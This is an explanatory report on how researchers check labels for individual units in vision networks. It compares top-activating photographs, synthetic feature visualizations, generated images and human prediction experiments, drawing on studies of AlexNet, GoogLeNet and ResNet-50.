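A label that fits every image that suggested it can still poorly predict how the unit responds to other images. Precision is the share of the unit's strong responses that fit the label, and recall is the share of the label's instances to which the unit responds strongly. Top-activating images give information about precision but almost none about recall.

### A unit for monarch butterflies

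Gale and colleagues, in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, describe a unit with high precision and very low recall for monarch butterflies. The unit is in fc6, a fully connected layer of AlexNet, so it gives one response per image instead of a map. They measured its responses to the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. Of the 60 that activated it most, 59 showed monarch butterflies, a precision of 98%. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, who also used the top 60 images, counted a unit as a detector if its precision was above 75%.

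The collection contains 1,241 photographs of monarchs. The top 60 images include 59 of them, so recall at that cut-off is about 5%. The others are spread over the whole range of responses, and 72 produce no response.

A lower cut-off raises recall but also lets in other images. To balance the two, the researchers looked for the cut-off with the highest informedness:

informedness = recall − share of all other images that are above the cut-off

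A perfect detector scores 1 and a unit that responds at random scores 0. The butterfly unit scored 0.82 at its best cut-off, yet the paper reports that more than 99% of the images above that cut-off did not show monarchs.

Most of that 99% follows from the rarity of monarchs. They make up one in 581 of the photographs, so even if the unit responded at random, 99.8% of the images above the cut-off would show something else. Suppose the cut-off admits 90% of the monarchs and 8% of the other photographs, which gives an informedness of 0.82. That is about 1,120 monarchs and 57,600 other photographs, so 98% of the images are not monarchs. If half the collection were monarchs, the same unit with the same cut-off would be wrong about only 8% of the images above it. (The reported 99% is slightly too high for an informedness of 0.82. The 72 monarchs with no response limit recall to 94%, and the share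 of other images then cannot exceed 98.7%.)

The paper also uses "false alarm rate" in two senses. In the methods section, it means the share of non-monarch images above the cut-off (8% in this example). In the results section, it means the share of images above the cut-off that are not monarchs (98%). A reader who applies the first definition to the reported figure would wrongly conclude that the unit responds strongly to nearly everything.

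The researchers also examined nearly 50 convolutional units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. They ranked 100,000 ImageNet photographs, including 300 of buses, by how strongly each unit responded. For every unit, at least 40 of the top 100 photographs came from classes other than buses. This probably overstates the errors, because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, so a photograph of a bus behind a traffic light may not be counted as a bus. The label "bus" was still informative for some units. One in VGG-16 had an average response of 158 to buses and 15 to other images, although only 53 of its top 100 photographs were of buses.

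### A wrong label or an incomplete one

Gale and colleagues conclude that the butterfly unit is not a butterfly detector and that it responds to some unknown features that are more common in photographs of monarchs. Alternatively, the unit may respond most strongly to monarch butterflies and more weakly to images with part of the same pattern, such as orange and black patches. In that case the label "monarch butterfly" is incomplete.

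Images from the whole range of a unit's responses can help to decide between these interpretations. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines a convolutional unit in GoogLeNet this way, using more than 800 images drawn in equal numbers from each band of response strength. Cammarata sorted the images by hand, without seeing the unit's responses, into four groups: curves at the unit's preferred angle, curves more than 45 degrees away from that angle, imperfect curves, and images without a curve.

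The unit's response differed between the groups. It was strongest for clear curves and weaker for curves that were too flat or slightly off the preferred angle. This unit's weak responses were therefore mostly to poorer examples of the labelled feature.

Even so, calculating recall could have made the label look bad. Strong responses are so rare that most of the images sorted as curves would have produced a weak response or none. The researchers did not calculate recall because errors in sorting the images would dominate the result. For example, if one image in 1,000 contains a clear curve and a person mistakes 1% of the rest for curves, about ten of every eleven images sorted as curves are mistakes.

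They instead estimated how much each kind of image contributes to the unit's average response, which gives strong responses more weight. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that average. Judging by pictures of what the previous layer contributed to the response, many of the remaining images seemed to contain faint curves that Cammarata had missed. But these pictures may favour curves, because they weight each earlier unit by its connection to the curve detector.

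### Sampling the whole range of responses

Having people check a label against every image in a dataset is expensive. At 0.4 cents per answer, having three people judge each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images costs $600 per label. A small random sample is cheaper but often useless. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000, there is a 91% chance that 90 random images will not include it.

Oikarinen and colleagues developed a cheaper method in *Beyond Top Activations* (earlier titled *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*). They measure the correlation between the unit's response and the presence of the concept, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. They choose images by importance sampling, picking the most informative ones more often and giving them less weight to compensate. An image is likely to be informative if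 it activates the unit strongly and gets a high score for the concept from SigLIP, a model that rates how well a picture matches a phrase.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 images seem likely to show a lizard. People could judge all 10, plus 10 of the other 990. Each likely image counts once, and each of the others counts 99 times because it stands for 99 images. If people find lizards in 9 of the likely images and none of the others, the estimate is that 9 of the 1,000 images show a lizard. But if someone mistakenly reports a lizard in one of the others, the estimate rises to 108.

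Mistakes of this kind are common, given the workers' 13% error rate. The researchers therefore use Bayes' rule to combine the answers with a starting probability that the concept is present. If that probability is 1% and two people both report the concept, the probability that it is really there is

(0.87² × 0.01) / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) = 31%

If SigLIP has already put the probability at 50%, the same two answers raise it to 98%.

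Importance sampling cut the number of images needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 30, and pooling answers cut the number of ratings by a further factor of about 5. Two people judged 90 images for each label, at 72 cents per label. The study checked 1,000 labels for $720, and the researchers estimate that the same accuracy would otherwise have cost $108,000.

The labels came from five programs, each of which labelled 100 units in the last stage of ResNet-50 and 100 in a vision transformer. Linear Explanations, in the version tested here, chooses the single concept that best predicts a unit's responses across all images. INVERT chooses the class name that the unit best separates from other classes, and Describe-and-Dissect uses language models to describe the top images. The table gives the average correlations:

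| Program | ResNet-50, 1% starting probability | ResNet-50, SigLIP starting probability | Average over both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.160 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.125 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.120 |

The researchers think Linear Explanations did best because it is designed to describe the whole range of responses. They suggest that programs based on large language models, such as MAIA, write labels that are too specific because they focus on the strongest responses. The comparison may somewhat favour Linear Explanations, because this version also uses SigLIP to find its labels. It came first even when SigLIP did not supply the starting probabilities, but SigLIP had still helped to choose the images.

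All these correlations are low. A correlation of 0.2 means that the label accounts for about 4% of the variation in the unit's response. Rating errors explain some of this, and a yes-or-no answer can't match a graded response exactly. But a single phrase also leaves out much of what a unit responds to. In an automated version of the test on ResNet-50, with SigLIP in place of human raters, Linear Explanations chose concepts from ImageNet's class names and scored 0.179 with one concept per unit and 0.292 with an average of 4.4.

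The automated test also covered Network Dissection and MILAN, which both use masked regions. They scored lowest among the programs that give simple labels (0.124 for Network Dissection and 0.092 for MILAN), so the researchers left them out of the human study. These scores are weak evidence against masks, for two reasons. Network Dissection's word list lacks the animal species that later layers of an ImageNet network often detect. The test also checked whether a concept was anywhere in the image, which suits labels for whole objects better than labels for small regions.

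### Generating images from the label

Another way to test a label is to make new images of whatever it names and see whether they excite the unit. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) automates this method. It prompts an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, with the label to make a set of pictures. It then averages the unit's response across each picture and compares these averages with those for a set of ordinary photographs, which serve as controls.

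CoSy reports two scores, AUC and MAD. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image excites the unit more than a randomly chosen control. MAD is the difference between the mean responses to the two sets, divided by the standard deviation of the control responses. For example, suppose two generated images produce responses of 6 and 4, and three controls produce 1, 2 and 5. The generated image has the higher response in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. The means are 5 and 2.67 and the standard deviation is 2.08, so the MAD is 1.12.

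Kopf and colleagues tested whether the scores could be used to distinguish correct labels from random ones, using 50 output units in each of four networks. The average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 with the true class names and between 0.44 and 0.49 with random names, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

They then compared labelling programs on 50 hidden units near the end of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. INVERT scored 0.96, CLIP-Dissect 0.95 and MILAN 0.44. INVERT has an advantage because it chooses labels to maximise AUC. MILAN has a disadvantage because it often produces phrases such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which an image generator can't draw reliably. A low score can therefore mean that the label is wrong or too vague, or that the generator failed to draw it. This is a particular problem in early layers, where units detect simple patterns that are hard to put into words. In ResNet-18,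 every program tested generally scored lower in earlier layers.

New images can also reveal that a label names the wrong part of the top images. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* gives the example of a unit that responds to cartons. Cats often sit in cartons, so a program given only the top images may label the unit "cat". Pictures generated from the word "cat" would mostly lack cartons and should barely excite the unit. The paper's own method uses real photographs to prevent this mistake. For each top image, it finds the most similar photograph among those that excite the unit less than average, such as a cat without a carton. It then looks for a label that fits the top images but not the matched photographs.

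### Discarding labels that fail

A labelling procedure can also include this kind of test. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) first select units that respond much more strongly to some images than to most. For each unit, they take the 20 photographs that activate it most, crop them to the region where the unit fires, and sort the crops into clusters in case the unit is polysemantic. They then use CLIP to choose two candidate labels for each cluster.

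To check a candidate label, the program generates images from it and measures the activation rate, which is the share of those images that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of real photographs do. For one unit in ResNet-18, the rate was 0.26 for "small round beards" and 0.98 for "curly dense coat". Both candidates came from the unit's top images, so only the test on new images showed how much better the second was.

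The average activation rate for the final labels in ResNet-50 was 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect. But the program discards every candidate whose rate is below the average and then recalculates the average from the rest. Suppose five candidates have rates of 20%, 60%, 70%, 90% and 100%, averaging 68%. Removing the two below average raises the figure to 87%, although no label has improved. When Ji and colleagues left out the verification step, their average was 72.9%, which is a fairer comparison with CLIP-Dissect's.

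Discarding bad labels is still useful, because a unit with no label may be less misleading than one with a wrong label. However, some correct labels will fail the check because of the generator. The researchers tested this with a ResNet-18 trained on satellite photographs, which looked very different from the generated images. Its average activation rate was 75.5%, compared with 84.4% for a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary scenes.

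### Which scores can detect a bad label?

A score for labels is useful only if it falls when a label gets worse. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen and colleagues) tests 18 scores by damaging correct labels. The missing-labels test simulates a label that is too narrow by removing the concept from a random half of the images that contain it. The extra-labels test simulates a label that is too broad by adding the concept to random images until about twice as many have it. A score passes if it falls noticeably in more than 90% of cases, both for real units and for simulated units that match a concept perfectly.

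Suppose a unit responds to exactly 100 of 10,000 images, and these are the only images of dogs. With the label "dog", precision, recall and IoU are all 1. If the label covers only 50 of the dogs, recall stays at 1 because the unit still responds to every image that fits the label. AUC falls only from 1 to 0.9975, because the 50 omitted dogs are far outnumbered by the 9,900 images of other things, but IoU falls to 0.5. If the label instead covers all 100 dogs and 100 other images, precision stays at 1 because every image the unit responds to still fits the label, but IoU again falls to 0.5.

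The results for real units, averaged over vision and language models, followed this pattern. The table shows how often each score fell. It uses this report's meanings of precision and recall, which are the reverse of the paper's:

| Score | Label too narrow | Label too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUC, as CoSy uses it | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% |
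| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Only five of the 18 scores passed both tests: correlation, IoU, F1, cosine similarity and AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall over all cut-offs. People who judge only a unit's top images measure precision, so they can miss a label that is too broad. CoSy can miss a label that is too narrow, and may give "beagle" as good a score as "dog" for a unit that responds to all dogs.

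Generated images make narrow labels especially hard to detect. Images made from the prompt "beagle" should show beagles, but the program has no record of which of its other images also contain them. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore advise against relying on generated images alone.

A good scoring method can also fail because of how the images are chosen. Correlation failed the extra-labels test when half the images were top-activating and half were random, because the top-activating images had too much influence. Importance sampling also samples top-activating images more often, but its weights correct for this.

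The researchers also tested the scores on units whose correct labels were known, such as output units. On a scale where 1 means that every correct label outscores every wrong one, correlation averaged 0.88 and precision 0.67. Correlation is therefore a good choice where people can judge real images from the whole range. The tests in *Contrastive Semantic Projection* measure how strongly generated images activate a unit, how well the unit separates them from random images, and how well its responses to real photographs correlate with SigLIP's scores for the label.

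### Pointing and describing

The checks so far start with a written label. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) tested whether people understood what they saw, partly because people can do well on forced-choice tests by ruling out the wrong answer. In one task, people clicked where they thought a feature would fire in a new image. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

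The features came from six vision transformers, not convolutional networks, and a second network had extracted them from the responses of many units. For each feature, people saw a synthetic image made with MACO together with nine top-activating photographs and RISE heatmaps of those photographs, so we can't tell from the study whether synthetic or real images helped more.

Colin and colleagues scored each click against a heatmap of the new image, with 50 for a spot of average importance and 100 for the most important spot. For example, if the average value in a heatmap is higher than 70% of its pixels, a click on a pixel that is higher than 85% of them scores 75, because 85 is halfway between 70 and 100. This scale makes features that fire in small areas comparable with features that fire almost everywhere.

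They scored descriptions in two ways. Plausibility is CLIP's measure of how well the description matches the most important regions of the nine photographs, with 0.19 expected by chance. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions are in meaning. The table gives the results, based on about 13,400 responses from 377 people:

| Network | Clicking | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
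|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B and ViT-S were trained on photographs with class labels, and the other four networks, which are similar in size to ViT-B, were trained on text or unlabelled images. People understood ViT-B's features better than those of the other four. Networks whose features fired in small, well-defined areas tended to score higher on both tasks.

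Clicking is the stronger test of understanding because it uses an image that people haven't seen. A plausibility check compares a description with the same photographs that suggested it, so a description can score well even if it fits only the images that activate the unit most strongly. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since several people can make the same mistake.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, with a correlation of only 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, but those features had the lowest scores for clicking and agreement.

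## Do synthetic and real images lead to the same label?

One way to test a label from synthetic images is to check whether it also fits the photographs that excite the unit. Gale and colleagues did this for AlexNet in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, which also describes the monarch butterfly unit.

They used a generator network to synthesise 100 images for each unit and arranged them in a ten-by-ten panel. The 3,299 panels covered all 256 units in conv5 (the last convolutional layer), half of the 4,096 units in fc6 (the fully connected layer after it) and 995 of the 1,000 output units. Five or six paid volunteers looked at each panel and said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. Those who answered "yes" gave it a simple name, such as "fish" rather than "goldfish".

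When at least 80% of the volunteers answered "yes" for a unit, the researchers compared the names the volunteers had given with each other and with the class of the photograph that activated the unit most. They accepted rough matches, so "glass" and "drink" both matched the class "beer".

| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Agreement between people's names | Names that matched the top photograph |
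|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 89.5% | 34.1% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 80.4% | 23.3% |
| Output | 71.2% | 59.3% | 96.5% | 95.4% |

The output units are a useful control because each stands for a nameable class. When people agreed that an output unit's panel showed an object, their name for it almost always matched the top photograph. But about 40% of the output units did not reach 80% "yes". Some classes may be unfamiliar, and some synthetic images are probably hard to read. The low figure for conv5 therefore doesn't prove that its units detect nothing nameable.

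Only 11 of the conv5 units reached 80% "yes" answers. If those answers had fallen on panels at random, about two units would have reached that level, so most of the 11 panels probably showed something. The volunteers largely agreed on what it was, but only about a third of their names matched the top photograph. With so few units, the standard error is 14.4 percentage points and the true match rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 62%, which is too wide a range to establish how often the two kinds of image agree in convolutional layers.

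Comparing a name with the class of one photograph is also a harsh test, because the class describes the photograph's main subject and a convolutional unit may respond to a small part of it. If the volunteers see wheels in a panel and the top photograph belongs to the class "tractor", the label "wheel" counts as a mismatch even though it could be correct.

The result can also depend on how researchers choose the photographs. For unit 183 in conv5, the volunteers said "dogs" and the top photograph showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest mean response was "monitor". This can happen if a unit responds strongly to a few photographs of one thing and weakly to many of another. For example, if a unit's response is 90 for one in ten retrievers, 0 for the other retrievers and 12 for every monitor, its mean response is 9 for retrievers and 12 for monitors. Gale and colleagues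 don't explain the response to monitors, so "dogs" may be only part of what unit 183 detects. None of the names for conv5 units matched the class with the highest mean response.

The 4.3% and the roughly 60% of units that crowd workers could name from real regions were measured differently. The crowd workers could name colours and textures, which counted as a "no" in the synthetic-image test, and one worker's judgement was enough. It is fairer to count only objects. In the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on scenes, 114 of 256 units (45%) had a valid label that named an object, which is still about ten times the figure for synthetic images. Part of the gap may come from the stricter agreement rule in the synthetic-image test, and from training one network on scenes and the other on objects.

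### Individual units in GoogLeNet

*Feature Visualization* shows synthetic images beside photographs for several units, which makes it easier to compare the two kinds of evidence. The researchers chose these units as illustrations, so they don't show how often each pattern occurs.

For unit 9 in layer mixed5a, "ball" is a good label for both the synthetic images and the photographs. The synthetic images, generated with a term that rewards differences between them, show several types of ball. The photographs would be more useful for learning which types excite the unit, because the synthetic images don't clearly separate footballs from golf balls or tennis balls, while sorting photographs into clusters tends to divide them more naturally.

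For unit 143 in layer mixed4a, the fur detector, the first synthetic image suggested the label "dog head". The photographs and the more varied synthetic images showed that "fur" was a better label. The photograph of the spoon was the most informative because it resembled fur but didn't show a dog. Photographs that all showed dogs would have fitted both labels equally well. The researchers had the label "fur" before they checked the photographs, so the photographs could have shown that the label was wrong.

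Photographs can also correct a label that seems convincing. *Curve Detectors* describes unit 406 in layer mixed4a, which seemed to detect upward-facing curves but also responded, for no obvious reason, to curves at two other angles. The photographs that activated it showed the tops of cups and pans from an angle, which makes a round rim look like a flattened circle. The researchers decided that "detector for tilted circles" described the unit better. They call this a judgement, because the unit is in a layer where the features begin to shift from abstract shapes to everyday objects.

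Synthetic and real images both show a mixture of subjects for unit 55 in layer mixed4e, the cat-and-car unit. *Feature Visualization* lists cats, foxes and cars, but Olah and colleagues left out the foxes in a later article that shares authors with the first. People can therefore agree that a unit is polysemantic and still label it differently.

### Curve detectors

The most thorough study of this kind, by Cammarata and colleagues, examines ten curve detectors in layer mixed3b of GoogLeNet. They wanted to show that these units respond to curves themselves, not to something that accompanies curves, and that they respond to curves of many sizes and colours. They also wanted to show that the units have no important second function and together cover all angles. They used several kinds of evidence because no single kind could support all these claims.

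They first synthesised images for these units, and every image showed curves, even when they rewarded differences between images. This is good evidence against a second, equally strong preference, but it provides little evidence about weaker responses.

Many of the photographs that most excited one unit, number 379, showed clocks, so someone who saw only those might have wrongly labelled it "clock". To find out what in the photographs excited it, the researchers calculated how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to its response. For example, if three of those units respond with 4, 2 and 5, and unit 379's weights for them are 3, −1 and 0, their contributions are 12, −2 and 0. The researchers then synthesised an image to excite the previous layer's units according to the sizes of these contributions. The results showed curves, which means that the clocks excited the unit because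 of their round outlines.

Photographs also showed that curves more than 45 degrees away from unit 379's preferred angle suppress it most, producing its most negative values before the network sets negative sums to zero. Masked regions can't show this, because they include only the places where a unit responds.

Next, the researchers measured how the units responded as photographs rotated. Each unit's response rose and fell in a bell curve around its preferred angle, and as one unit's response faded, another's grew. The photographs had no measurements of angle or radius, so the researchers also drew their own curves. Simple drawings raised unit 379's response to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. The unit responded most strongly to curves with an angle and curvature similar to those in the synthetic image.

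Drawings made it possible to change one property at a time. The unit responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and changes in colour and brightness made little difference. Sharp corners excited it less than curves did, and the response increased as the researchers rounded the corners. This matters for the label because the unit might otherwise have been responding to any shape that pointed in the right direction. Straight edges within a narrow range of angles partly excited it, which makes sense if an edge is treated as a curve with a very large radius.

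*Curve Circuits* (2021), a follow-up article, reports evidence that doesn't depend on finding or synthesising an image for each unit. The researchers worked out from the network's weights how it detects curves, then built artificial curve detectors by hand. Across a range of radii and angles, the artificial units responded to drawn curves roughly as the real ones did.

The label "curve" is still incomplete. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could change the response by several standard deviations. The synthetic images also contained short lines at right angles to the curve, which the researchers call combing. Nobody knows whether these lines reflect real objects, such as wheels with spokes or clocks with marks around the rim, or are a side effect of how the network builds its curve detectors.

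Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on curve detectors and spent months, although they say they understood the basics at first glance. But curve detectors are an unusually easy case, because they are close to the input and a program can draw any curve. Researchers studying a unit that responds to dog faces can't as easily draw every face or vary one property at a time.

### Units with several facets

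A synthetic image and a set of photographs can differ because one label covers things that look very different. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) calls these appearances facets. An output unit for grocery stores, for example, has to respond both to rows of fruit and to a shop seen from its car park. The photographs show these scenes separately, but ordinary activation maximisation may mix parts of both into one picture.

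Their method synthesises a separate image for each facet. It takes the 1,000 photographs or patches that most excite a hidden unit, from a set of 50,000, and sorts them into ten clusters by the responses they produce in the unit's layer. It then averages the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and starts activation maximisation from that blurry average instead of from noise. The user has to choose the number of clusters, and the researchers had no way to find the true number of facets.

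The method revealed no noticeable facets for units in the first two layers of CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet. From the third layer on, the images for a single unit differed slightly in colour and pose, and in deeper layers they differed in the number and type of objects.

For convolutional units, the synthetic images closely resembled the photographs in their clusters. As with VITAL, this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the photographs also supplied the starting image. But the starting image doesn't always determine the result. When the program maximised the output unit for ostriches, it produced ostriches even though it started from an average of images that mostly showed wild dogs, cows and giraffes. The synthetic image was the better guide in that case, because only about 50 of the 50,000 photographs are from the ostrich class, so most of the top 1,000 had to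 show something else.

In another test, the program started from a photograph of a fish on grass and changed it to maximise the output unit for fishing reels. It added more fish instead of reels. Many training photographs for that class show a reel next to a fish, so the network had probably learned to treat fish as evidence of a reel. The synthetic and real images lead to the same label here, but a person relying on the class name would miss the unit's response to fish.

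Synthetic and real images were harder to reconcile for units in the fully connected layers. For one unit in fc6, the synthetic image looked like a turtle wearing goggles. The top 15 photographs included turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks, which suggested the label "something underwater". But the clusters from the top 1,000 also contained bells, human faces and trucks. Nguyen and colleagues always got a very similar turtle, even when they started the synthesis from images of faces or cars.

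They then made heatmaps of the pixels that seemed to drive the response. These highlighted round outlines, including those of heads, wheels and a bell, so the unit might respond to a shape like a pair of goggles. The researchers couldn't tell whether it did, or whether it combined several unrelated concepts or was one part of a pattern spread over many units. Testing the unit on plain drawn circles, as Cammarata and colleagues tested their units on curves, might help to decide. If the circles excited it strongly, "something underwater" would be a poor label.

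The program may produce the turtle from every starting point because it is the easiest picture to reach, so this doesn't prove that the unit has a single meaning. When the program started from stuffed peppers and maximised the output unit for bell peppers, it seemed to draw whole ones. The network may not respond to the stuffing, or whole peppers may be so much more common in the training photographs that the program tends to produce them.

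### Labelling directions instead of units

If a unit is polysemantic, the synthetic image may show one feature it responds to and the top photographs another. One option is to label directions instead of units. A direction is a weighted combination of the units in a layer, such as twice one unit's response plus half of another's.

One reason directions may be easier to label than units is superposition, in which a network stores more patterns than it has units. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that units can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, a layer with two units could represent dogs in one direction and cars in another at right angles to it. If neither direction lines up with a unit, each unit responds to both dogs and cars, even though there are enough units for each pattern to have its own.

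Labelling only units can miss some curve detectors. The ten curve-detecting units in mixed3b leave two large gaps in the range of angles. Other units, which each respond to curves at two different angles, help to fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) looked for directions in the same network with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each set of responses using a few patterns from a long list. It found additional curve detectors that filled gaps. It also found that some units that had seemed impossible to interpret contributed to directions with clear meanings.

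Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested whether people find directions easier to recognise. They chose 80 units from across a ResNet-50. For each unit, they took the 300 photographs that excited it most and looked for ten directions in its layer, using the approximation

A ≈ ZDᵀ

Here A is a table of responses with one row per input and one column per unit. Each column of D is a direction, and each row of Z records how much of each direction an input contains. None of the numbers can be negative.

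Suppose a layer has two units, and that dogs produce the response (4, 0) and cars produce (4, 4). The first unit responds equally to both, so the photographs that activate it most are a mixture of dogs and cars. Combinations of the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) can also describe these responses. The response to a dog is 4 times (1, 0), and the response to a car is 4 times (1, 1), with none of the other direction in either case. If a researcher ranks the photographs by the amount of (1, 0) in these combinations, only dogs appear at the top.

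From each set of ten directions, the researchers kept the one that was most often the strongest in the 300 photographs. People then saw nine images that strongly activated a unit or direction and nine that barely activated it. They chose which of two new photographs belonged with the strongly activating images, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Reference images | People | Directions | Units |
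|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 138 | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| Photographs with similar subjects in both sets | 133 | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| The same, with some synthetic images | 122 | 80.0% | 74.1% |

The researchers matched the subjects because people could otherwise succeed without recognising the pattern. In one trial, people could easily rule out a photograph of a monkey because the unit clearly didn't detect monkeys, but what it did detect was hard to say. The matching only partly worked because some units had few suitable photographs. In the last stage of the network, the advantage of directions over units was 8.2 points without matching and 17.1 points with it. The advantage also tended to grow with depth.

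To test synthetic images, the researchers replaced four of the nine photographs in each set with images made by MACO. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points for directions and 2.1 points for units, compared with the matched photographs, which suggests that the two kinds of image didn't complement each other. In the last stage, people were right about units 68.3% of the time, compared with 80.2% in the original test, although part of that drop came from matching the subjects. The synthetic images may have suggested different patterns from the photographs, or people may have found it tiring to compare pictures in two styles. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

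The advantage of directions also depends on which direction the researchers choose. When they kept the direction that was most often strongest across 2,900 photographs instead of 300, accuracy was 81%, not significantly better than the 78.8% for units. Even a well-chosen direction describes only one pattern that excites the unit. In the example with dogs and cars, a person who labelled only the direction (1, 0) would know about the dogs but not the cars.

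In the 2026 version of the study, Colin and colleagues also tested VGG-16. They measured how closely each network's directions lined up with single units and found that ResNet-50's directions were spread over more units, a sign of greater superposition. People found ResNet-50's patterns easier to recognise than VGG-16's when they looked at directions, but not when they looked at single units.

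## Which images help people predict a unit's response?

Someone who understands what a unit detects should be able to tell which of two new photographs excites it more. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used this idea to compare synthetic images with real ones in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Their test measures how well people can predict a unit's response after looking at each kind of image. Participants didn't have to write labels, so they could do well without being able to put the pattern into words.

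### A choice between two photographs

The researchers studied GoogLeNet. In each trial, a person saw two photographs in the middle of a screen, one that excited a unit strongly and one that produced one of the unit's lowest responses. Nine reference images that also excited the unit strongly appeared on the right, and nine that produced very low responses appeared on the left. The person chose the middle photograph that seemed to belong with the images on the right and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. They had no time limit, and the screen showed the correct photograph after each answer.

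The reference images were either all synthetic or all real. The researchers made the synthetic images using the method in *Feature Visualization*, with the channel objective and the term that rewards differences between images. They made the images on the left in the same way, but minimized the unit's response. The real images came from ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which the researchers ranked by the mean of the unit's activation map. These photographs were not masked, so people had to work out which part of each one mattered.

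### Accuracy, speed and confidence

In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 units, five from each of nine layers. Each person judged every unit with synthetic references, with real references and with none, and saw different test photographs each time. Without references, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance. It was 82% with synthetic references and 92% with real ones, which led to less than half as many mistakes.

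When participants answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs than with synthetic images, and they were much more likely to give the highest confidence rating.

People did better with real reference images in most layers, including early layers that detect stripes and colours and later ones that detect parts of objects. Accuracy didn't rise or fall steadily with depth, although the first and last of the nine layers seemed slightly harder with both kinds of image. These comparisons are rough because each layer had only 50 answers for each kind.

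One early unit seemed to distinguish horizontal stripes from vertical ones. The photographs showed this clearly but the synthetic images did not, which is surprising because stripes should be easy for a program to draw. The researchers suspect that the problem came partly from the diversity term and partly from settings they had not adjusted for each layer.

For a few units, the synthetic images were more useful. With one unit near the end of the network, four of the ten people chose correctly after seeing real images, compared with nine after seeing synthetic ones. A unit in an earlier layer had the opposite result. In both cases, the researchers thought the less helpful set of images was too varied. With ten answers per unit, some differences of this size could be due to chance, but they are a reason to look at both kinds of image when one set has no obvious theme.

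Nine of the 45 units were hand-picked because their synthetic images looked easy to interpret. Most came from the examples published with *Feature Visualization*. People did only slightly better on these nine than on the 36 randomly chosen units. The difference was not significant for either kind of reference image on its own (p = 0.18 for synthetic images and 0.59 for photographs), but it was significant when the researchers combined the two (p = 0.035), so hand-picking may have a small effect. Even for the hand-picked units, people were more accurate with photographs than with synthetic images.

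The researchers also asked people how intuitively the synthetic images explained the photographs that excite a unit. Opinions varied widely, and the average was neutral. Some found the synthetic images exhausting to interpret, and four said their gut feeling was more reliable than careful study. The researchers were often surprised that people had chosen correctly.

### One reference image or eighteen

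The second experiment had 23 participants, ten of whom were experts, and covered 80 units. The researchers varied the number of strongly activating references (one or nine) and whether people also saw the same number of weakly activating ones. Accuracy was higher with photographs in all four layouts. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest sets of references, along with the first experiment:

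| Experiment | Reference images | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nine strong, nine weak | 92% | 82% |
| Second | Nine strong, nine weak | 91% | 72% |
| Second | One strong | 73% | 64% |

Experts did no better than people who knew nothing about convolutional networks. This suggests that researchers can run such tests with ordinary volunteers, and that experience with synthetic images doesn't make them much easier to use.

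With nine images of each extreme, accuracy with photographs was almost the same in both experiments, but accuracy with synthetic images was ten points lower in the second. The reason is unclear. The second experiment used a different selection of units, none of them hand-picked, and people had less practice with each layout because they judged 20 units in a row instead of 45. The advantage of photographs is well supported, but its size is uncertain, since it was 10 points in the first experiment and 19 in the second.

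People predicted a unit's response better from a single photograph than from a single synthetic image, even though a synthetic image should have its greatest advantage when there is only one reference. One photograph of a dog on a sofa doesn't show whether the unit responds to the dog or the sofa, while a synthetic image should contain little besides the pattern that excites the unit.

### Do the photographs have an unfair advantage?

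One objection is that real reference images look more like the test images, which are also real. According to the study's project page, the question is essentially which of the two test images in the middle is more similar to the reference images on the right. A person can answer that by comparing colours, backgrounds or the general look of a scene, without knowing what the unit detects.

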